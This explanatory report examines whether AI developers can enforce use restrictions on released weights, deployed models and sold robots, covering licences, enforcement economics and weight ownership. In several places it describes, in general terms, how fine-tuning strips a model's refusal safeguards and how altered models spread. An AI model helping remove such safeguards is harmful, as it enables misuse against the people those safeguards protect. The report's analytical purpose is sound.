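# Can developers enforce use restrictions after AI hardware or model weights leave their control?

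## What leaves the developer's hands, and what enforcement takes

Companies that develop AI models, robots and drones commonly attach use restrictions, which are rules on what the product may do or who may use it. Typical rules forbid weapons work, mass surveillance, or commercial use without a paid licence. Developers put most of these rules in a licence, a sales contract or an acceptable-use policy (AUP), which is a list of forbidden uses that the licence or contract incorporates by reference.

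A use restriction is fairly easy to enforce while the developer runs the system, because the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks it. But many AI products run outside the developer's control. A farmer owns a drone, a ministry runs a model on its own servers, and anyone can download a published model and keep it. The developer must then rely on the law, on locks built into the product, or on both. How well either works depends on what the developer handed over and who is breaking the rule.

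### Weights, fine-tuning and firmware

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and with a small amount of code they make up a working model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the report estimates, but the weights fit in a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

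The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further, often on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose, such as medical images or legal drafting. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, found that customising a model typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but a user with the weights can use fine-tuning to remove that behaviour.

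Firmware is low-level software, stored in a device, that controls the device's hardware. In a drone, it reads the motion sensors, sets the speed of each motor, and may hold a map of places where the aircraft will not take off. In an AI chip, it starts the processor, sets its power limits, and may check that any new firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The main difference from weights is that the manufacturer designs the device that runs the firmware, and so can build it to reject anyone else's software. A weights file will run on any computer with enough memory and processing power, and the model's developer seldom makes that computer.

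### Four kinds of release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. Fewer categories are enough for analyzing enforcement, as long as they also cover hardware.

| Kind of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by the developer | Requests, outputs, account details | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | Any account, or the whole service |
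| Model run inside a customer's own systems | Little beyond what the customer reports | Only later versions, if the customer installs them | Future supply and support |
| Machine sold to a buyer | Whatever the machine sends back when online | Firmware, if the owner lets updates in | The machine, if it has a remote shut-off and a connection |
| Weights anyone may download | Public traces, such as modified copies posted online | Only later releases | Its own download page |

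A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit how fast a customer sends requests, detect odd activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. In one study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. Counts of bans don't measure how much misuse went unnoticed, but they show that a host can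 find many violators and act against them without asking a court.

Hosts also have limited knowledge of their users, so they may be unable to block only the forbidden ones. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so within a short time it switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

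Developers lose most of this power once a model runs inside a customer's own systems, even when the customer is a single known organisation with a signed contract. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, it has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) shows that courts had split in that dispute by September. The claim is still plausible, because outside suppliers cannot normally see into a classified network. The developer's remaining leverage is the contract and the customer's wish for the next version.

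How much control the seller of a machine keeps depends on engineering choices made before the sale. A robot that must contact the manufacturer's server every week sends back a good deal of information and can receive new restrictions after the sale. A robot that works offline does neither. In both cases, the buyer has physical access to the robot, with as much time and as many tools as the buyer is willing to pay for. The order of the table is therefore approximate, and a connected robot may leave its maker with more control than a software company has over a model on a sealed government network.

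Publishing weights is more final than anything in the first three cases. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Some developers do not use a site that can remove the model. Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA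 describes as designed to evade control by any one party.

Developers of open-weight models can still learn something about how their models are misused. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they watch for abuse on comparable hosted models, track modified versions that people post publicly, and share warnings with other companies. These methods can reveal kinds of misuse but rarely identify a particular user. Users of the largest models are a little easier to find, because those models need equipment that few people own. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and a developer can contact the legal department of the company that operates one.

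### The legal route

A developer can enforce a use restriction by law only if the rule binds the user, someone notices the breach, the developer can identify the violator, the violator is within reach of a court, and the remedy is severe enough to matter to them.

Open-weight models lack use restrictions more often than public debate would suggest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) surveys the licences of the top 500 open-weight models and finds that 61.4% use permissive licences, mostly the standard software licences Apache 2.0 and MIT. These standard licences cannot restrict the field of use, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves them, does not allow it. The permissively licensed models therefore usually have no use restriction to enforce. Only about a fifth of the 500 come with an acceptable use policy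 or a separate use policy. Even where a policy exists, Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms of service can at most bind the people who deal with the company.

Whether the chain deters anyone is a matter of arithmetic. A violator who weighs costs against benefits will obey when

d × i × w × R > G

where d is the chance that the developer detects the breach, i the chance that it can then identify and reach the violator, w the chance that it then wins, R the loss that the remedy inflicts, and G the violator's gain from the breach. Each chance assumes success at the step before, which is why they multiply. A rule that does not bind the user enters the formula as a w of zero.

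In a hypothetical case, a developer detects one breach in ten, can identify and reach half of the violators it detects, wins 40% of those cases, and can expect a remedy of $1,000,000 when it wins. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $1,000,000, or $20,000. A company that stands to make $50,000 from the forbidden use will go ahead. To deter it, the developer would need a remedy above $2.5 million, or would have to detect more than one breach in four. If the chance of detecting a breach, reaching the violator, or winning the case is zero, no remedy is large enough.

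Enforcement also depends on what a suit costs the developer. In the same invented case, suing a violator whom the developer has already found is worth 0.4 × $1,000,000, or $400,000, if the whole remedy is money paid to the developer. If the suit costs $500,000, a developer that looks only at the money will not bring it, and a violator who knows this need not fear being sued by the developer. Henderson and Lemley doubt that expense is the main obstacle, since the companies concerned are among the largest in the world. They put more weight on the uncertain legal case (w). They found at the end of 2024 that no model developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or a court order over its terms. By then, users of open image generators had made sexual images of real people without consent, in breach of terms that almost all such models carry. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather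 than a developer, sued website owners for misusing open models in this way.

The formula is incomplete. Violators act on the odds they perceive, which may be far from the true ones, and R should include lost customers and bad publicity as well as damages. G is the gain over the best lawful alternative, so a company that can get the same work from a permissively licensed model has little reason to breach a stricter licence. It can comply with the restriction and still do what the restriction was meant to prevent. Good alternatives are increasingly available. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

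### The technical route

A developer can also try to make the forbidden use impossible, or at least difficult. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, keep dangerous material out of the training data, lock a machine's firmware, or build in a remote shut-off. The developer doesn't need to know who the user is, and these measures apply equally to people no court can reach. A lock deters people when breaking it would take more money or effort than the forbidden use is worth to them, which is a simpler test than the legal one.

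Once weights are released, a developer can at most hope to influence how hard the safeguards are to remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so practical defences can only make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Filters outside the model are weaker still, because a user who runs the model can leave them out. NTIA warned that one skilled person can remove the safeguards and then distribute the altered model freely, after which everyone else only has to download it.

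Technical measures cannot enforce some restrictions. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a fraudulent email that looks identical to an innocent one. A model that will write the innocent email will also write the fraudulent one, because they differ only in what the sender intends. Many common restrictions have the same problem. Software can detect a request for a nerve agent more readily than it can detect that a user lacks a commercial licence.

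### Who breaks the rule

Claims that use restrictions "work" or "do not work" often have different violators in mind, and it helps to separate four.

Careless violators have not read the terms or have forgotten them. They gain little and don't calculate whether a violation is worthwhile, so the inequality hardly applies to them. A clear notice, a form to fill in before the download, or a default setting will stop many of them, even if it is easy to get around.

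Legal action is well suited to commercial violators, who want to save a licence fee or sell a forbidden service. A company has a registered name, assets that a court can seize, and customers who may ask about its licences. Both i and R can therefore be high, while the uncertain terms are detection and the strength of the developer's legal claim.

Criminals hide, which lowers both d and i, and the remedy means little to them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who make it already risk prison, and a claim for breach of licence adds almost nothing to that risk. A developer can put technical obstacles in their way and provide evidence to the police.

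States are the hardest case for both technical and legal enforcement. They can pay experts to defeat a lock, and a foreign army has little reason to fear a private company's lawsuit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited, and concludes that legal protections give little practical security once weights are public. This is persuasive for armies, but it does not follow for a software company with an office in the developer's own country, because the developer can sue that company.

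The four labels describe motive and legal exposure more than ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) instead sorts possible misusers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes largely determine how strong protections must be, and they vary within each of the four groups. A well-funded criminal gang with a year to spare may get through protections that would defeat a small state agency, and a hobbyist with no skill may only need to download what the gang has posted.

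## What the licences, usage policies and sale terms forbid

A developer can win a case over a use restriction only if a judge can tell what the restriction forbids. Commercial terms are mostly clear, since they usually set limits on something countable, such as users or revenue. Safety terms restrict purposes and subject areas instead, and are often much harder to apply.

### The Llama 4 licence, clause by clause

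Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) includes most of the kinds of terms a restrictive model licence can have. It covers the open-weight language models Meta released on April 5, 2025. Meta treats anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes the models, as having agreed to it. The licence lets them use, copy, modify and redistribute the models worldwide for free. Meta grants these permissions under its intellectual property "or other rights", a cautious phrase because it is unsettled whether a company can own model weights.

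Very large companies do not get these rights automatically. If the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release, the company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. Llama 2 had the same threshold in 2023, and Fortune (2023) interpreted it as an attempt to lock out rivals. For Llama 4, only the number of users in March 2025 counts, so a company that had 600 million then and has 900 million now can keep using the models for free. It is less clear whether a start-up would need a separate licence if a company over the threshold bought it in 2026, because the two were not affiliates when Llama 4 was released.

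Meta also withholds its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images or sound as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. This exclusion is at the end of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) rather than in the licence. The exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain such a model. A software company based in Berlin therefore may not build on these models, even on servers in Texas, but its staff may use an American product built on one. An American company with a branch in Berlin may build on them.

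The licence incorporates the whole acceptable-use policy by reference, which makes it binding. Most of the policy's bans concern unlawful acts, activities that risk death or injury, and deception. One ban limits the right to modify the models by forbidding users to intentionally remove safety measures. Fine-tuning a Llama model so that it stops refusing harmful requests is therefore a breach, whatever the user does with the model afterwards.

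Anyone who passes on Llama models, or a product containing them, must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". If they publish a new model trained on Llama's outputs, its name must begin with "Llama". The requirement to include the licence is a weak flow-down clause, because the distributor need not write the restrictions into its own contract with the recipient. Meta relies on each recipient accepting the licence by using the model. But the policy forbids users to "allow others to use" Llama for the banned purposes, so a careful distributor has some reason to put the restrictions in a contract anyway.

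Meta may end the licence if the user breaches any term, and the user must then stop using the models and delete them. The licence sets no fixed damages, gives Meta no right to inspect a user's computers, and does not require proof of deletion. Meta provides an email address where anyone can report policy violations and unlicensed use, but it does not promise to act on the reports.

### RAIL and Gemma

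Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are templates for any developer who wants to forbid harmful uses. The initiative behind them began in 2019, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The best-known version, OpenRAIL, lets people use, modify and share a model freely as long as they pass on its use restrictions. Early adopters included the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

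*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 licences made with the initiative's online generator. The generator puts ten clauses into every licence, including bans on weaponry and warfare, on impersonating people without their consent, and on medical advice from unaccredited systems. It also offers fifteen optional clauses, none of which appeared in more than a quarter of the licences. The generator's designers, rather than the developers using it, therefore chose most of what these licences forbid. Military bans had been rare in earlier licences. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared eight licences and found that no more than two contained any particular military restriction, while seven forbade breaking the law.

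Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to Gemma models released before April 2026 and have a much stronger flow-down clause than Llama's. Anyone who distributes Gemma must include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their agreement with the recipient, and must notify later users of the restrictions. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. The terms also cover any other model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. The forbidden uses are listed separately in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), under which Google can change them, so a company that checked the policy before building a product may have to check it again.

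Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. In practice, it can restrict only copies on its own cloud service.

### Open-source licences with a usage policy beside them

Google dropped these terms for its next generation of models, announcing on April 2, 2026 that they would be the first in the family under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026).

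The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition rules out such lists by forbidding licences to discriminate against "fields of endeavor", such as commerce, genetics or weapons research. The rule reflects an older principle of the free-software movement, that people should be free to run a program for any purpose. It also helps programmers, who often combine hundreds of components in one product. If each component had its own list of forbidden uses, they would have to check every list to work out how the product as a whole may be used. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

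Some developers use an open-source licence and publish a usage policy alongside it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that this does not work with Apache 2.0. The licence does not expressly prohibit use restrictions, but it grants broad rights unconditionally, lists all the conditions for redistribution, and does not require users to accept anything. A separate policy may therefore have no legal force, because the licence has already given the user permission.

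The conflict hardly matters for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI describes their Apache 2.0 licence as subject to a usage policy, but the *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss only requires users to comply with applicable law. OpenAI is far stricter about the models it hosts, whose use it can police. Its *Usage policies* (2025) forbid academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and employment without human review. A service that writes students' essays would break these rules if it used a hosted model, but if it ran gpt-oss, it would break the gpt-oss policy only where the law forbids such services.

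Of the 500 models surveyed on January 11, 2026, 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Custom licences with an acceptable-use policy, such as those for Llama and DeepSeek, covered 17.8%, and Gemma's terms covered another 3.4%. A further 15% had no explicit licence. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the total. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them, but the models' documentation does not mention it, so many users have probably never seen it.

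More models now have licences with use restrictions, but they make up a smaller share. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 models under RAIL licences on Hugging Face, or 24% of all models there with a licence. In the 2025 study, they found that the share was 12.1% of almost 650,000, or roughly 78,000 models. The later study also used a broader definition of RAIL, so the share may have fallen by more than these figures indicate.

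### Moonshot's commercial thresholds

The Chinese company Moonshot AI restricts commercial use of its models but leaves harmful uses to the law. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) for the Kimi K2 model adds one condition to the MIT licence. A commercial product that uses the model must prominently display "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A similar display clause was later at issue in a dispute over the coding tool Cursor.

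The licence that Moonshot AI published with the *Kimi-K3* weights in July 2026 goes further. It applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that gives outsiders access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

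The licence exempts purely internal use. A large cloud company that uses K3 to answer its customers' questions would still need an agreement, even if it did not sell access to K3, because those customers receive the model's outputs. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price. Those prices are compatible with widespread compliance, but they do not show which providers had signed an agreement.

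### Robots and graphics cards

A robot's buyer needs the manufacturer's software to run it, so the seller can attach restrictions to both the sale and the software licence. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* restricts the company's four-legged robot in both ways. Buyers may not intentionally use Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. They also may not use it for illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purposes. Any of these uses voids the warranty and automatically ends the software licence, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions. The terms normally prevent each side from claiming indirect losses from the other, but that protection does not apply to prohibited uses.

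Before the first delivery, American police forces must also publish a policy on how they will use Spot, which should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. The terms do not specify what the policy's rules on these subjects must be, so the requirement informs the public more than it limits the police.

The company has more power over robots it leases. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease*, also revised in December 2025, the company remains the owner, may inspect the robot on ten days' notice, and forbids subleasing without its consent. If it receives credible information that a customer intends to break a material term, it can treat that as a default and repossess the robot before any harm happens. When it sells a robot, its main remedies are to withdraw the software licence and disable functions.

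Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* describes a pledge by six robot makers not to weaponize their robots. One of the six was Unitree, a Chinese maker of cheaper machines. The pledge binds the companies but not their customers. On its product pages, Unitree asks users not to make dangerous modifications or use the robots in a hazardous way, but this request is much weaker than a sale term with a stated penalty.

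Nvidia has used a software licence to restrict how buyers use its consumer graphics cards. At the end of 2017 it added a ban on data-centre use to the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that runs the cards, with an exception for blockchain processing. Buyers owned their cards outright but needed the driver to get full use of them. The ban protected sales of Nvidia's more expensive data-centre cards. It plainly covered a warehouse with thousands of GeForce cards, but the licence did not define a data centre, so a university with ten cards in a server room could not be sure whether the ban applied.

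### Where the wording fails

Most of these restrictions have a clear core. The trouble comes with ordinary, often harmless uses that the words also seem to cover.

| Restriction | Clear breach | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: operating "transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" | The model steers a crane | A chatbot answers crane drivers' questions about the manual |
| Meta: "Guns and illegal weapons" | The model helps to design an untraceable pistol | A licensed gun shop writes its stock list |
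| McDuff and colleagues' RAIL generator: use for law enforcement or asylum processes | An agency predicts which asylum seekers will commit crimes | A charity translates asylum forms |
| BLOOM's OpenRAIL licence: to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | A user sends someone a stream of abuse | A critic writes a harsh restaurant review |
| Moonshot AI: "meaningful control over the inputs" | A company sells programmers direct access to K3 | A chatbot app lets users type whatever they like |
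| Boston Dynamics: to "harm or intimidate any person or animal" | The owner mounts a rifle on Spot | An airport uses Spot to scare geese off the runway |

Read literally, the restrictions cover most of the doubtful cases, since the charity is using the model for an asylum process and the geese are animals. A court might excuse these uses because of the rule's purpose, but users have to decide whether a use is allowed before any court does. Meta's policy is also unclear because it lists its subjects under a general ban on activities that risk death or injury. A gun shop could argue that its stock list poses no such risk, and Meta could answer that the policy expressly names guns as an example.

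Boston Dynamics can settle some doubtful cases before it sells a robot. It refused to supply Spot for a haunted house attraction, an executive said in a 2020 Associated Press story carried by NDTV. A developer that publishes weights usually does not discuss intended uses with its users, so the wording of its terms alone has to make clear what is forbidden.

The lawyer Kate Downing criticised the RAIL terms in 2023 for this kind of vagueness. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) also found the wording unclear and asked whether developers wanted to fight abuse or just avoid feeling bad about enabling it.

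The people who wrote the RAIL licences have responded to the general problem, though not to Downing by name. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues proposed that developers choose from a standard set of clauses and adapt them somewhat in fields such as medicine. They also argued that restrictions deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because companies have legal teams that check the terms. In 2025 they acknowledged that the clauses had not been tested in court and that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking".

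Standard wording would help in the long run, since one court ruling on a clause could guide everyone who uses it, but until then the clause is no clearer. The asylum clause is already one of the ten that the generator puts into every licence, and the charity would still not know whether it may translate the forms. The argument about legal teams is plausible, but the 2024 paper relies on interviews with four people who had released projects under such licences, not on evidence about how users behave. Legal teams may also respond to a vague licence by avoiding the model, even when the planned use is harmless. A fraudster has no legal team and will not be put off by the wording, so vague terms may mostly deter people the developer had no wish to stop. Google seems to have felt some of this pressure from its users. It listed "clarity" among the benefits of moving Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0, and wrote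 that developers would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

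## Whether anyone owns model weights in law

Whom a developer can enforce a licence against depends on what the developer owns. An intellectual-property right, such as a copyright or a patent, holds against everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student downloads a model, clicks "I agree", and posts a copy on a file-sharing site, where a surveillance company downloads it without seeing any terms. If the developer owns a copyright in the weights, the company needs permission to copy them, and only the licence offers it. The developer can therefore sue the company for infringement if it ignores the licence's conditions. If nobody owns the weights, the developer may still have a claim against the student but will struggle to find one against the company.

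Open-source licences depend on ownership too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes them as copyright licences at their core, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* notes that most of them have no effect on material that copyright does not cover. Even if a developer owned the weights, US courts would allow an infringement suit only over limits tied directly to the copyright permission, and would leave the licence's other promises to contract law.

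### The case against copyright

Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright law probably does not protect weights. Their argument starts from the rule that a US copyright needs a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said that a work made with AI meets this rule only if a person, not the machine, controlled its expression, such as the rhymes and wording of a poem. The Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user says what to depict and the machine determines how.

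Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an algorithm sets billions of weights, and no engineer decides that a particular one should be 0.1 rather than 0.2. They consider developers' control over the weights at least as remote as a person's control over what a model produces from their prompt.

The best-known court case on the human-author rule began when Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his machine as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Model weights are a harder case because an AI company would name its engineers as the authors, and Thaler's case does not settle how much control they would need to have had.

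Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C.) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. The law review essay *Shadow Derivatives* traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case about a book explaining a bookkeeping system. The author's copyright covered the explanation but not the system, so anyone could use it. Weights look more like the system than the book, because they specify how to turn an input into an output. A Lawfare article about free speech rather than copyright similarly distinguishes source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other, from weights, which only instruct machines.

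Ordinary software complicates this argument. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor follows. Copying object code can infringe copyright even though people cannot readily read it, as a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is protected because of the human writing it comes from, and that weights come from no such text. People do write the training program, but the weights are not a translation of it, since the same program produces different weights when run on different data.

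A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. US law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents with some creativity, and in *Feist* (1991) the Supreme Court found too little creativity in a telephone directory. Most developers gather and filter their data automatically, often drawing on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available online is a creative selection. Even if it were, the copyright would cover the dataset, and the developer could extend it to the model only by showing that the two are substantially similar.

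A developer might get around this by writing some original text, training the model until it memorises the text, and then claiming that the weights file is a stored copy of it. But authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the theory that models store copies of their works, so few AI companies would want to help prove that theory.

### Three replies

Copyright may protect model weights from being copied whole, even though they are functional. In the cases where courts denied protection to functional parts of software, the defendants had generally copied one element, such as an interface, and written the rest themselves. A person who downloads a model copies all of it. Congress also chose to protect software, all of which is functional. The Copyright Act defines a program as instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result, and weights arguably meet that definition.

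A British ruling supports part of this reply. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that a neural network, including its weights, is a program for a computer. The court also saw no reason to distinguish in law between instructions created by a computer and those created by a person, according to IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026). However, this was a patent case, in which being a program counted against the applicant, and the court did not have to consider who, if anyone, was the author.

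Under the European version of the functionality objection, a work gets no copyright if its technical function dictated how its maker expressed it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers this the hardest obstacle for weights, because each one is an instruction that can only be expressed as that number. This may be true of a single weight, but different files of weights can perform the same function. If an engineer swaps two units in the same layer of a network, along with their connections, the numbers appear in a different order and the model behaves exactly as before. Retraining the model from a different random start also produces different numbers, often with similar performance.

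A developer could therefore argue that function did not dictate its particular file. But that file resulted from chance rather than a person's choice, so the developer would still have to identify a human author. If the file contains no human expression, copying all of it does not copy anyone's expression.

Developers might count as authors of model weights because of the choices they make when building a model. They decide which sources to include and in what proportions, write example answers, and discard training runs that turn out badly. CONTU, a commission that advised Congress on copyright and computers in the 1970s, wrote in a report reproduced by Digital Law Online that works made with a computer result from data, a program and "the direct discretionary intervention of a human". *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms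 and parameters is enough to make someone an author. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can steer a model, for instance towards a political viewpoint, and can sometimes edit particular behaviours closely, but argue that most of what a model does still comes from automated learning.

This reply probably works better for small models than for large ones. An illustrator who draws 300 pictures and fine-tunes a model on them has made many creative decisions, some of which are visible in the model's output. A company that trains on most of the public web has a weaker claim, although its model may be worth far more. But even the illustrator did not choose the values of the weights, so a court could decide that the copyright covers only the pictures.

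A developer can avoid all these objections by claiming copyright in the code supplied with the weights, usually a small program that loads and runs them. Because people wrote this program, it is the part of the package most likely to have copyright protection. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the UN's intellectual-property agency, similarly says that for neural networks copyright protects only the code. A developer could sue a company that copied the program in breach of the licence. But the weights also work with other programs written for the same architecture, so a violator can delete the developer's code and use someone else's. The claim therefore helps mostly against companies that copy the whole package without replacing the code, and it does not settle whether the weights themselves are protected.

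### What courts and copyright offices had decided by late 2026

No American or European court or copyright office is known to have decided whether a developer can own a copyright in a model's weights. In February 2026, *How to protect an AI trained model*, by the French intellectual-property firm Dreyfus, called the status of weights uncertain for lack of case law. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found no settled precedent and considered protection unlikely. The closest thing to a ruling comes from China, where the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held in March 2025 that unfair-competition law, but not copyright law, protected the architecture and parameters of a Douyin model, according to China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*.

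Meta came close to raising the question in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley recount that recipients began to contest the notices, and that Meta gave up as the copies spread. Developers have a reason to avoid a test case. While the law is unclear, a cautious company may follow a licence it could have ignored. If a developer sued and lost, everyone would know they could copy its weights without infringing copyright.

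European courts have ruled on whether weights contain copies of other people's works, which is a different question from whether anyone owns the weights. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in 2025, the English High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion do not store the works used to train it (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). A Munich court took the opposite view in a case about song lyrics and OpenAI (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office wrote that training may produce weights that contain copies (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *US Copyright issues pre publication version of 3rd report on AI training*, 2025). Getty's appeal was due to be heard in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

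None of this gives developers a right over their own weights. If the Munich court is correct, songwriters may be able to stop someone from copying a model that has memorised their lyrics, but the defendant is the company that trained the model.

### Trade secrets, patents and databases

Trade-secret law fits weights better than copyright does because it can protect functional information that nobody wrote. *Shadow Derivatives* explains that the information must be valuable because it is secret, and that its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that installs a model on a single customer's servers under a confidentiality agreement can meet both conditions. Putting the weights on a public website ends their secrecy and therefore their protection. The developer can still keep its training data and methods secret, but that does not restrict what people do with the finished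 model. Trade-secret law also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so it gives the seller of a robot only limited protection against a buyer who takes it apart.

A patent still applies after the invention is published, and applicants must disclose how the invention works to get one. It also binds people who have never heard of the patent holder. French law, like that of other European countries, excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patents, though Dreyfus notes that an invention using an AI model may qualify if it has a further technical effect. The UK Supreme Court made this exclusion easier to overcome in *Emotional Perception*, which concerned a system for recommending music and other media that provoke similar emotions. The judges held that a neural network is not excluded "as such" when the claimed invention runs on some form of hardware.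 They sent the application back to the patent office, where the applicant must still show that its system is new and inventive.

A patent covers a technique, not a particular file of numbers. If a developer patents a better way to train models, it can stop rivals from training that way, but someone who downloads a finished model is not training anything. A patent on how the model runs could apply to that person. However, many developers have already licensed such patents to users by releasing models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission to use contributors' patents that cover the software.

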